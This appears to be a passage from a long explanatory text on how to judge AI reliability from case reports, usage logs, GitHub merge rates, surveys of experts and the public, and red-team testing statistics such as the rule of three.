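Suppose that 1,000 filings contain an invented citation, that someone notices 40% of them, that judges mention half of those in decisions, and that 60% of these decisions reach the database. The database would then list 120 cases. If opponents checked more carefully and noticed 80%, it would list 240, even though lawyers were inventing no more citations than before. We therefore can't tell from the count alone whether a rise comes from more AI use, worse habits, better checking or wider publicity.

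The database also leaves out every AI-assisted filing that was correct, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate. 500 known cases would be 0.5% of 100,000 AI-assisted filings but 0.005% of ten million, and nobody knows the total. The true rate would also be higher than one calculated from known cases, because some false citations went unnoticed.

A lawyer doesn't need the rate to decide whether to check citations, though. Looking up a citation takes a few minutes, while filing a false one can bring a fine and public embarrassment. The Avianca case alone showed that checking is worthwhile. Someone deciding whether AI saves lawyers time overall would need to know much more.

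These cases are also better evidence about invented citations than about AI's legal work in general. Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a cited case exists. Checking whether a real case supports the argument takes much longer, so such errors are probably more common than the court records suggest.

### Viral failures and showcase successes

OSS Scanner's work on curl could support two opposite accounts of its reliability. In September 2026, an Anthropic employee using the scanner found one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time. In rare conditions, the flaw could have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. In November, the same service submitted a finding that was completely wrong. The patch it proposed would have replaced correct code and created the vulnerability described in the finding.

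An enthusiast could post the first finding and a sceptic the second, and both would be telling the truth about the same product. The two findings are opposite extremes of the product's results. Most of the others were minor bugs that no user had run into, and few people would post about those.

*Public beliefs about AI behavior anchor to the right tail of performance*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that people judge AI by its most impressive results because those spread, while failures are too repetitive and boring to share. The essay offers no measurements, and its claim about failures seems wrong. The car-wash question, for example, spread because AI failed at it in a funny way. People share results that surprise them, and what surprises them depends on what they expected.

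The number of viral failures may not fall even as AI improves. If people make 100 million requests a day and one in a million goes wrong in a funny way, there are 100 new screenshots a day. If that rate then falls by 90% while use grows tenfold, there are still 100 a day, so someone who follows AI through screenshots will see no progress.

Successes that people share can be just as misleading. Suppose an agent asked to build a computer game succeeds one time in ten. If 20 people each try it once, there is an 88% chance that at least one will have a working game to show. Viewers can reasonably conclude that the agent can build a game, but they would be wrong to expect it to succeed on their first attempt.

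A tool's results also depend on what others have already found. When Anthropic introduced its model Mythos in April 2026, many news stories called it dangerously good at finding security flaws. The first Mythos scan of curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team reduced these to one minor vulnerability, and he concluded that the hype was mostly marketing. A reader commenting on *High-Quality Chaos* pointed out that Mozilla had just fixed 271 defects in Firefox after using Mythos. But earlier AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so Mythos had fewer easy bugs left to find there. The scan was a fair test of what Mythos added for curl, but it was poor evidence of what the model would find in code that nobody had scanned.

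Stories about AI can also keep circulating after they stop being accurate. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that many users still believed made-up AI reports were flooding curl, though these had practically disappeared in the spring. His 2025 complaints had spread widely and were accurate when he made them. Some of the confusion also comes from the word "slop", which some of his critics use for anything made with AI, whether or not it is correct.

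### Work that leaves no story

Most successful uses of AI give people nothing to report. If a chatbot drafts an email and the recipient answers it, no outsider will learn that AI was involved. A legal brief written with AI looks like any other brief if all its citations are real.

Stenberg usually recognises AI-assisted reports by their length and wording. If a researcher uses AI to find a flaw and then explains it in two short paragraphs in their own words, he sees fewer of these signs and may credit the researcher alone. A maintainer who identifies AI by faults in the writing will tend to associate it with those faults.

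AI can also prevent problems that people would otherwise have reported. The curl team uses AI to review proposed changes, and these reviews regularly find mistakes that the developers correct before release. Users who would have lost data because of one of those mistakes have no incident to report.

But bad AI work that nobody notices goes unreported too. Charlotin's database omits false citations that no opponent checked, just as it omits correct ones. If an office has used a chatbot for a year without an incident, the answers may have been good, or nobody may have checked them. To find out which, someone would have to carefully check a random sample of the year's answers.

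### How to read a case report

A company that sells AI claimed in the subject line of an email that AI had found 45 vulnerabilities in curl. Assessing that claim starts with who made it and what they stood to gain. The company had an interest in a high number, and it had rated its own findings. The maintainers who cut the number to five had their own reason to be strict, because every vulnerability they accept means more work for them.

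It also matters how the story reached you and whether you would have heard it if things had turned out the other way. Stenberg published the result for the whole batch, good and bad, so you probably would have. With a screenshot or a product demonstration, you almost certainly wouldn't. If you can estimate how much more likely you were to hear about a failure than a success, you can correct for the difference with the odds rule for a reviewer's filtered cases.

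Finally, it helps to find the denominator and check what it counts. The scanner made 45 claims, and its success rate was 11% counting only vulnerabilities, or 91% counting anything worth fixing. Neither figure accounts for the flaws the scanner missed, because nobody knows how many curl still has. If a story has no denominator, you can try a few plausible ones, as with the court filings. If your decision would be the same for all of them, the story is enough to act on. Otherwise, you need a count of the attempts.

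## Usage logs and pull-request records

A company that runs a chatbot can count every conversation people have with it, and GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, can count every pull request. Both therefore have the denominator that a court database or a viral screenshot lacks. But their records often contain little evidence of which conversations and pull requests went well.

### How a log study works

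Anthropic publishes detailed studies of Claude usage logs in a series called the Economic Index. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled a million Claude app conversations and a million API records from one week in November 2025. Businesses use the API to build Claude into their own software.

To protect privacy, Claude reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as which occupation the task belongs to, how long a person would need to do the task alone, and whether Claude completed it. The researchers then analyse the totals.

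Appel and colleagues tested the questions on a small set of conversations that they had permission to read because users had sent feedback about them. Answers to a simple question about success matched a human researcher's ratings better than answers to an elaborate one did. Appel and colleagues are confident the answers point in the right direction, but warn against treating any as exact.

Claude counted 67% of the app conversations as successes. If it recognises 95% of real successes and mistakes 10% of failures for successes, the true success rate is also 67%. If it instead mistakes 50% of failures for successes, the true rate is 38%. Claude probably misses many failures because it sees only the conversation. For example, someone may thank Claude for a spreadsheet formula and find out a week later that it was wrong.

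These logs don't include people who gave up on Claude or who use only another company's chatbot. The low opinions of newcomers who quit after one bad answer are therefore missing.

### Success by type and length of task

Claude rated 78% of conversations about managing personal life as successful, compared with 61% of those about developing and debugging software. This may not contradict Karpathy's account, in which AI is at its best with code, because people probably ask for harder things when they program. Failures are also easier to see in coding conversations, since a crash leaves an error message in the chat, while bad advice about a family budget may leave no sign there that it was wrong.

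The success rate in the API sample was 49%, perhaps partly because each record is a single exchange. An app user can reply to a bad answer and get a better one, and the whole conversation counts as a success. If an agent gets a step wrong and corrects it in the next step, the API sample may contain a failure even though the job went well.

The researchers also had Claude estimate how many years of schooling a person would need to understand each request, as a measure of how advanced the request is rather than how educated the user is. In the app, tasks below high-school level succeeded about 70% of the time and college-level tasks 66%. Countries whose users wrote more advanced requests had lower success rates. US states with more advanced requests had higher success rates, but this relationship disappeared after adjusting for other differences. Appel and colleagues suggest that people in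 more educated countries may attempt harder tasks, which could lower their success rates.

Success in the API sample fell from about 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45% for those over five hours, crossing 50% at 3.5 hours. In the app, it declined so slowly that a straight line through the data would reach 50% only at about 19 hours. On METR's software tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours.

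METR gives every model the same tasks, while Anthropic's users choose their own. Suppose an office has 100 tasks that take five hours each, and Claude can do 20 of them. If the staff can partly guess which ones and bring it 30 tasks, including 15 that it can do, the success rate in the logs will be 50%. If they brought it all 100, the rate would be 20%. Appel and colleagues point out that a better model might not raise the success rate in the logs, because people may give it harder work.

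### Learning or leaving

The conversations of Claude's longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. In Axios' *America's next class war* (2026), Anthropic's Peter McCrory took this to mean that "you can develop skills that make you better at getting value" from AI. According to Anthropic, these users were also less likely to hand Claude a whole task and more likely to work through it in several rounds.

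But McCrory and his co-authors also noted that they couldn't observe people who had signed up a year earlier and since stopped using Claude. Suppose 100 newcomers never get better at using it. Half of them succeed in 75% of their conversations and half in 55%, so the average is 65%. If 45 of the more successful half and 15 of the others are still using Claude six months later, the average among those who remain is 70%, a 5-point gap produced by departures alone.

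Comparing users within the same task doesn't rule out the possibility that less successful users leave. Two people may both ask for financial models, and the one who writes vague requests may fail and quit. Anthropic would need to follow the same people over time. If those who stayed had already succeeded 70% of the time in their first week, the gap would come from who leaves. If they had started at 65%, practice would be a better explanation, provided that better models hadn't raised newcomers' results over the same months. Both learning and leaving probably contribute, but the published figures don't separate their effects.

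### What people report and what the logs show

For its June 2026 report, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to a sample of up to 20 of each person's sessions. The survey asked users what share of their work tasks AI could already do entirely on its own. Their answers were systematically higher than the share of tasks in their occupations that Anthropic had seen people do with Claude, but lower than the share that a language model could do in theory.

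The survey and the logs measure different things, so both could be right. Suppose an accountant's job has ten tasks and AI could do five of them. If accounting firms allow AI for only three, and accountants use ChatGPT for one of those, Claude's logs will show two tasks, while an accurate survey answer would be five. The logs could also overcount the tasks AI can do, if people keep bringing Claude a task it gets wrong.

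The survey answers probably overstate what AI can do in the average job. Anthropic excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions, and about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers. Respondents who more often handed whole tasks to Claude also thought AI could do more of their work. They may have learned this from the results, or delegated more because they already believed it.

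People with at least 15 years of work experience put the share about 10 points lower than people in their first year. When Anthropic asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned work that needs judgment and knowledge of the situation. Newcomers may not yet know how much of a job depends on these, or they may have been given easier tasks.

The logs are clearly the better guide to how much work people now give Claude, but they poorly reflect what AI could do because they leave out other companies' tools and everything nobody has tried. AI could probably do more than the logs suggest and somewhat less than these users believe. To find out, someone would have to test AI on a representative sample of the tasks in each job.

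### Merge rates on GitHub

Claude's logs include code that developers threw away but seldom show what happened to the code they kept. GitHub's public records show whether a project merged a pull request, but not the failed attempts before it.

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collected 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 33,596 in projects that more than 100 GitHub users had starred, or publicly bookmarked. These pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the agents are now old.

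Projects merged 71.5% of these pull requests. The rate was 84% for documentation, 64% for bug fixes and 55% for changes meant to speed up a program. OpenAI's Codex produced almost two-thirds of the pull requests and had by far the highest merge rate. The other four tools had a combined rate of 51%.

*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses 7,156 pull requests from the same set. It includes only closed ones that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, in projects with certain open licences.

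| Tool | Merged, all pull requests (Ehsani and colleagues) | Merged, closed and seen by someone else (Pinna and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | 82.6% | 77.9% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 71.9% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 61.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 68.0% |

The gap between Codex and Copilot shrinks from 40 points to 10, although the agents and the period are the same. Other selections change the order of the agents; *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), for example, puts Claude first. Across all of public GitHub, Willison found a merge rate of 84.2% for 146,000 Claude Code pull requests in October 2025, 25 points above Claude Code's rate in the popular projects.

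### Why projects reject agents' work

Pull requests can be rejected for reasons other than bad code. Ehsani and colleagues examined 600 rejected pull requests and found that 38% closed without meaningful engagement from a person. About 23% duplicated other work, and 17% failed automated tests or builds. Only 3% were rejected mainly because the code was incorrect, though some of those that no one meaningfully engaged with presumably had errors too.

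*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) covers only pull requests that had human comments, in projects with at least 500 stars. Of 353 rejections, 35.7% were clear failures by the agent and 31.2% had other causes, such as a newer change replacing the pull request. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason.

Projects rejected 37% of the 9,799 pull requests from which Peralta and colleagues drew their sample. If the sample's proportions hold for the full set, clear agent failures account for about 13% of pull requests. If every unexplained rejection was also the agent's fault, the figure rises to 25%. In either case, someone who took the rejection rate as the failure rate would judge the agents too harshly, unless many of the merged pull requests were also faulty.

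Some merged pull requests succeeded partly because of human help. In 15.4% of the 364 that the researchers examined, a reviewer had edited the code directly or given feedback that led to changes.

### Who submits and who reviews

Merge rates depend heavily on what developers discard before submitting. Suppose two tools each write 100 patches, half of them good, and projects merge only the good ones. Users of the first tool discard 40 of its 50 bad patches and submit the other 60, so its merge rate is 50 out of 60, or 83%. Users of the second tool submit all 100, so its merge rate is 50%.

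*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) reports that Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests through the developer's own account, while Copilot and Devin use bot accounts. Developers may check code more carefully when it goes out under their own name. That could explain part of Codex's lead, though Claude Code's 59% suggests it doesn't explain everything.

A fairer comparison uses the same people and projects. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Watanabe and colleagues in which projects merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than human ones from the same developers.

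The human side of any such comparison is uncertain, however, because researchers usually recognise an agent's work by a mark it leaves, so they count unmarked AI-written code as human. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* found such marks on 21% of the public pull requests it had sampled by the end of October 2026.

Many merges also involve no independent judgment. In the popular projects, Russo found that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of being opened. Only 39.7% of all agent pull requests received a review or comment from another account.

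Reviewing may have become more common since then. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agent pull requests without a review fell from over 50% early in the data to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human ones. But Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, examined 2,019 pull requests from mid-2026 and found that the person who opened the pull request also merged it in 95% of cases, and that nobody else had approved it in 90%. The first study gives every project equal weight, however many pull requests it has. Hua counted pull requests by frequent Claude Code users, who work mostly in their own repositories.

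Projects also differ in how readily they accept agents' work. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied 1,262 agent-written changes meant to speed up software. Acceptance ranged from 33% in projects that had merged few of their other agent pull requests to 84% in those that had merged most.

Qi and colleagues then ran 30 of the merged changes to see whether they worked. Eighteen delivered the promised improvement. Of the other 12, three fell short of it and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Of the 23 rejected changes that the researchers managed to run, six did what the agent had claimed. The researchers chose the merged and rejected changes by different rules, so the two success rates aren't strictly comparable, but merged changes do seem more likely to work.

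### A stronger model with the same merge rate

On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order cut off all customers' access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most Fable 5 users switched to Opus 4.8, which had scored about 11 points lower on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Hua followed 297 of these developers and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but not Fable 5.

The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). It fell by 0.9 points across five ordinary model upgrades. Both changes could be due to chance. Hua concludes that higher benchmark scores didn't lead to more finished work, probably because developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do.

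The merge rate had little room to rise. In the week before an upgrade, developers who later switched already had about 94.5% of their pull requests merged, and 84% of these developers had every one merged. A developer who needed four attempts with the old model and one with the new one would open and merge a single pull request either way.

The number of pull requests merged per week is better evidence for Hua's conclusion, because it could have risen if the new models had saved developers time. Developers who upgraded merged 2.4% more than those who didn't, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more. A doubling of output in the first week is therefore very unlikely, but a gain of several percent fits the data as well as no gain.

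## Surveys of experts, workers and the public

Hua's pull-request counts don't show whether a developer who merged no more code than before took on harder tasks or worked fewer hours. Researchers can find out by asking, and they can also survey people who don't appear in company logs because they gave up on AI or never tried it. But people's roles affect both who responds and how they answer. People who use AI all day have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about it than people who tried it once. Better recruitment can correct that imbalance, but respondents will still answer mainly from experience with their own tasks and tools.

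### How non-response moves an average

*Non-response bias* is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. Suppose 10,000 programmers receive an email asking how many times more valuable AI has made their work. For 2,000 enthusiasts the true answer is 3, and for the other 8,000 it is 1.2, so the true average is 1.56. If 5% of the enthusiasts and 1.25% of the others reply, all truthfully, the researchers get 100 answers from each group. The response rate is 2% and the average answer is 2.1.

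Enthusiasts were four times as likely to reply, so the ratio of enthusiasts to others rose from 1:4 among the programmers emailed to 1:1 among those who replied, just as a filter raised the odds of failure among the cases a reviewer saw. Emailing ten times as many programmers wouldn't change the average. In general, the error in the average equals the covariance between people's chance of replying and their answers, divided by the average chance of replying. Here the error is 0.0108 ÷ 0.02, or 0.54.

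A low response rate therefore allows a large bias but doesn't prove that there is one. With 200 replies, all or none could have come from enthusiasts, so the average could be anywhere from 1.2 to 3. If 9,000 people had replied, the average would have to be between 1.4 and 1.6.

### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. It found them through GitHub, university and conference directories, X, and its own staff and their contacts. About 2% of the people it emailed replied, though the response rate was much higher among staff and their contacts. METR paid about 70% of the participants an average of $200, which may have attracted some people without strong feelings about AI.

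The median participant said that AI had made their work 3 times as fast and between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question about value. METR had expected the figure for speed to be the higher of the two, because people with AI take on jobs that weren't worth doing before. For example, a researcher might spend 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. If AI made no difference to the other 36 hours, the whole week's work would have taken 3.9 times as long without it. But if hardly anyone needs the website, the week's work is worth little more than before.

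METR asked participants about value in three ways: how long equally valuable work would have taken them without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI an employer would need, and what fraction of the value they could have produced without it. METR intended the first and third questions to give matching answers, but they didn't, so some of the spread between 1.4 and 2 comes from wording.

METR asked about different years in the same wording. The median answer was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and participants expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR points out that 1.3 is consistent with what the developers in its first productivity trial believed at about that time. But those developers were actually slower with AI. The match suggests that people describe their impressions consistently, but it isn't evidence that the impressions are right.

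The median participant also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because Claude estimated the salaries and employers receive most of the benefit. Participants also did not have to pay the amounts they named.

Participants who used AI more, or had used it for longer, reported larger gains. They may really have gained more, which would give them good reason to use AI more. But people who overestimate their gains will also keep using it, and the survey can't distinguish real gains from overestimated ones.

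Experience in the job seems to have the opposite effect on trust from experience with AI, as it did among the Claude users Anthropic surveyed. So a finding that "experienced" developers trust AI more or less than others do is hard to interpret unless we know whether they are experienced with AI or with programming.

METR examined the seven participants who gave a figure of 10 or more for at least two of the value questions. It could inspect published work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two more because their descriptions didn't match its sense of what agents could do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this showed greater speed or output more than greater value. The last two gave too little information to judge.

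These seven cases are a poor guide to the other 342, because people who misread a question or exaggerated wildly are likely to be among those who gave the largest answers. Removing all seven would hardly change the medians. METR also relied partly on its own view of what agents can do, and its staff were the most sceptical people in the survey.

### Why METR's own staff gave the lowest answers

METR's employees reported smaller gains in value from AI than any other group it examined. METR suggests that they may know about its earlier finding that developers overestimated how much AI helped them, and so lower their answers, either to something closer to the truth or too far. Alternatively, their work may include fewer tasks that AI does well, or give them less freedom to switch to such tasks. METR leans weakly towards the view that its staff are correcting their answers accurately.

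We can roughly estimate that correction from METR's first trial, in which developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 ÷ 0.80). An employee who felt twice as productive and applied the same factor would report being about 1.3 times as productive. That answer would be accurate only if people still overestimated by as much in 2026, with much better tools. METR's second trial can't settle whether they did, because it lost too many of its keenest AI users. Low answers are equally consistent with an accurate correction and an excessive one, so METR would have to measure what its staff achieved to tell which.

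The explanations based on differences in work are easier to test. METR could ask staff and outsiders about the same task, such as cleaning a particular dataset. If its staff still gave lower figures, differences in their usual work couldn't be the whole explanation. METR also asked participants how they divided their working time, so it could compare its employees with outsiders who divide theirs similarly.

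Response rates may matter too. If most of METR's staff answered, their figures include people with no special enthusiasm for AI, while similar people elsewhere probably ignored the email. In the imaginary survey, the strangers who answered the email reported 2.1. If everyone replied in an office with the same mix of programmers as the whole population, they would report 1.56. They would seem sceptical even though they had gained as much from AI as everyone else.

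The staff's professional contacts also replied at a high rate, so their answers offer a partial check. If their answers were as high as the strangers', response rates would be an unlikely explanation. Low answers would be harder to interpret, because many of the contacts have presumably heard about the trials too. METR's preferred explanation is plausible, but the survey gives little reason to favour it over uneven response rates.

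### What Anthropic's staff and the public expect

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared Anthropic's employees with US adults in *The AI expectations gap*. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the public. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while only 5% of US workers thought the same about their own.

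But the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. According to a Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the researchers asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, ranging from everyday emails to Nobel-level discoveries. They surveyed 1,334 employees and 10,980 members of the public in August 2026.

Employees of an AI company and the public disagreed less about today's AI than about the AI of 2030, which is strong evidence against the idea that role mainly distorts people's view of the present. The employees use the strongest models every day, and most of the public don't. If that difference in experience determined what they believed about AI's abilities, they should have disagreed at least as much about today's AI. The two groups also reasoned alike about jobs, since in both groups the people who expected AI to do more of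 their own work expected higher unemployment.

However, the questions covered what AI can do, not how often it fails, so the answers show agreement only about capability. Two people can agree that AI writes emails as well as a skilled professional even if one has to correct one email in fifty and the other has to correct one in five.

The researchers also left out people who answered "don't know", an option only the public had. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose it, depending on the question. People who have hardly used AI are presumably the most likely to choose it, so leaving out these answers may make the public's view of today's AI look closer to the staff's. If we count the "don't know" answers as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery, the 39% falls to between 31% and 34%.

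The two groups did disagree about the present when asked about their own work. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Both groups could be right, since the staff do more programming and have better access to strong models. Both could also be overestimating, as METR's developers did. Either way, people in different roles seem to broadly agree on what AI can do but have very different experiences of how much it helps them.

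Those experiences could explain part of the disagreement about 2030, because someone whose job has changed completely in a year will find further change easier to imagine. But the belief may also have come before the job, since people who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to apply to an AI company. Once there, they also have a financial interest in its success. To separate these explanations, Anthropic would need to ask new employees the same question on their first day and again a year later.

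The public's answers came from an online panel that people sign up for, which misses anyone who doesn't use the internet. In a repeat of the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen to 44%. That is a big change for one month, but it is still 47 points below the share among Anthropic's staff in August.

### What AI experts and the public worry about

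*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, the latest expert-public comparison from the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, shows a similar pattern with a much broader group of experts. Pew surveyed 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 US adults between August and October 2024. Similar shares of the experts (70%) and the public (66%) were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. But 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

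Here too, people who give similar answers may estimate the failure rate differently, because an expert who thinks errors are rare might still worry that hardly anyone checks for them.

The result also depends on which experts reply. Pew built its list from authors and presenters at 21 conferences, and it couldn't weight the responses because nobody has reliable figures for the whole profession. Among the experts who answered, 63% of men and 36% of women expected a positive effect. The overall figure was 56%, so about three-quarters of them must have been men. An evenly split sample would have given about 50%, although it would not have matched the profession's actual mix.

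Experts' trust in companies also varied by employer. Six in ten university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business. According to EMARKETER's *Experts miscalculate consumers' AI trust and use*, experts also overestimated how much the public used AI, and 79% thought that consumers used it several times a day. Some of the gap may arise because people don't notice the AI inside other products, but experts whose colleagues use AI constantly could easily overestimate public use.

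Pew's survey of the public seems to have the same weakness as METR's. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 87% of the panel members Pew approached in February 2026 responded, but that the cumulative response rate is only 3% when counting people who declined to join the panel or later left it.

That 3% is probably much less harmful than METR's 2%. Pew recruits panel members from randomly chosen home addresses and surveys them regularly, so most of the people it loses are gone before they receive any given set of questions about AI. They may have been busy or disliked surveys, but those reasons are only loosely related to their opinion of chatbots, so the covariance is small. Pew also weights the answers so that groups such as graduates count in proportion to their share of the population.

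### Who answers surveys of AI researchers

Researchers who survey the AI profession usually email everyone who has recently published at certain conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) had a response rate of 21%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) had 2,778 participants from six publication venues, a response rate of about 15%. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), based on a May 2024 survey, had a response rate of 6.2%. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) reports that 4.25% of the authors contacted from one 2026 conference completed its survey, and 2.84% from another.

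Researchers seem to have become harder to reach, but these rates aren't strictly comparable. The 6.2% includes everyone who answered the first question, while the two lowest figures count only people who finished a 49-question survey on checking citations.

Survey designers try to stop opinions about AI from influencing who replies. The invitations for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* didn't mention the survey's content, and those for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* mentioned only that the survey was related to AI. This should reduce bias among people who decide from the email alone, but respondents can still leave once they see the questions.

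Checks for non-response bias have mostly been reassuring. In the 2017 paper, the researchers compared 406 respondents with 399 randomly chosen people who hadn't replied, and ruled out a large bias from the demographic characteristics they measured. Grace and colleagues also found no sign of a large response bias. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a survey of authors from two conferences in 2018, in which respondents were cited less than non-respondents and were more likely to be academics. The researchers didn't consider these differences worrying, but an excess of academics could matter on a question about trusting AI companies, because academics and industry experts were far apart in Pew's survey.

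These checks all compare people's characteristics, not their opinions. If the enthusiasts in the imaginary survey had the same ages and employers as the other programmers, a demographic check would reveal no problem with the average of 2.1.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which describes a survey from about 2013, reports an attempt to find out what non-respondents thought. The researchers had worried that people who thought human-level AI unlikely were not responding, so they wrote personally to 28 non-respondents and persuaded three to answer. Two of the three expected human-level AI earlier than both the mean and the median of their group, and the third's answer fell between the mean and the median. These answers don't support the worry, but three is a very small number, and the other 25 people still didn't respond. One conference speaker had refused to answer because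 they thought the questionnaire was biased and ignored AI's failures.

The way researchers ask a question can matter as much as who answers it. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would have a 50% chance of being able to outperform humans at every task, and asked others how likely machines were to reach that point by a given year. The answers implied a wait of 17 years for the first wording and 34 for the second, a difference that a perfect response rate would not have removed.

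Interviews let researchers explain their views, but they usually involve even more selection than surveys. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 25 of 182 invited researchers agreed to take part, and 10 of the 25 came through professional contacts or other participants. The interviewers asked participants to suggest people who disagreed with them, which is a good way to find more arguments but can't show how common each view is.

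Researchers who have recently seen the same AI system at work can also judge it differently depending on their role. The organisers of AAAI, a large AI conference, added AI-written reviews to the human ones for its 2026 meeting and then surveyed everyone involved. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports 5,834 responses, in which authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than the reviewers and chairs did. Authors may value detailed comments on their own papers, while chairs need help deciding which papers to accept, and reviewers were in effect rating a competitor. But the paper warns about self-selection, which could have affected the groups differently. Authors pleased with a thorough AI review had a reason to respond, while chairs with dozens of papers to handle may have responded only if something went wrong.

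### Eighty thousand volunteers

The largest samples often come from people who volunteer. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview during one week in December 2025, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Claude conducted the interviews and sorted the answers. Unreliability was the most common concern, raised by 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3%. Yet 81% said AI had taken a step towards what they wanted from it, so many people who worried about errors evidently still found it useful.

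If these people were a random sample, the margin of error on the 26.7% would be only about 0.3 percentage points, but that margin accounts only for chance. The interviews missed everyone who had never opened an account and probably most of those who had given up on Claude. People who dislike chatbots are also unlikely to accept an interview with one, and those who did accept may have been more polite about AI than they would have been with a human interviewer. The 81% is therefore probably higher than it would be among everyone who has tried AI. The 26.7% could be too low because doubters were missing, or too high because heavy users have more chances to notice errors.

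At about the same time, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans, including people who don't use AI, through the polling company YouGov and weighted the results to match the census. That survey is much better for estimating what share of Americans hold an opinion, while the interviews are more useful for learning what kinds of failure users run into.

Readers often see such results only after a headline has simplified them. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* covers Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 users. About 33% said AI could handle between 30% and 60% of their tasks, 14% said between 60% and 90%, and around 4% said their entire job. These groups total 51%, so the headline seems to count people who may have meant only 30%. The share who thought AI could do at least half of their work could be anywhere from 18% to 51%. Employed US adults in the expectations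 survey, who were asked a slightly different question, on average expected AI to be able to do 28% of their working hours by 2030.

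## Red-team findings and pre-release tests

Red-teamers look for failures deliberately, often before a model's release, whereas most of the people in these surveys ran into failures while using AI to get something done. As with other case reports, readers can't tell from a red-team finding how common the failure is unless they know how many times the testers tried and under what conditions.

### What a break and a clean record can prove

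Suppose each attempt to make a chatbot break its rules has a 0.1% chance of working, independent of the others. A team that tries 5,000 times then has a 99.3% chance of at least one break, because the chance that every attempt fails is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.7%. At a rate of 1%, a break would be practically certain, and even at 0.01% the chance would be 39%. A report that a team broke the chatbot is therefore compatible with any of these rates, although the highest is a hundred times the lowest.

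We would learn much more from the number of breaks, because the team should expect about 50 if the break rate is 1% but only 5 if it is 0.1%. Red-teamers usually know that number and how many attempts it took. Their readers often don't, because a report describes the breaks and leaves out thousands of unsuccessful attempts. Reviewers also see a filtered set of cases, but this filtering is more extreme. As a result, a red-teamer may well be calmer about a model than people who have only read about the findings.

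This arithmetic also applies when testers find no failures. If a system failed 1% of the time, the chance of 300 independent trials all going well would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So after 300 trials without a failure, we can say with about 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 1%. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, because the upper bound after *n* trials without a failure is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 2.996 ÷ *n* when *p* is small.

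A bound of 1% is not very reassuring for a popular service. With a million such requests a day, the service could fail nearly 10,000 times daily and stay within that bound. To rule out a rate above one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. They would need more if they missed some failures. Testers who notice only 70% of failures learn as much from 300 trials as perfect observers would from 210, so their upper bound is 1.4%.

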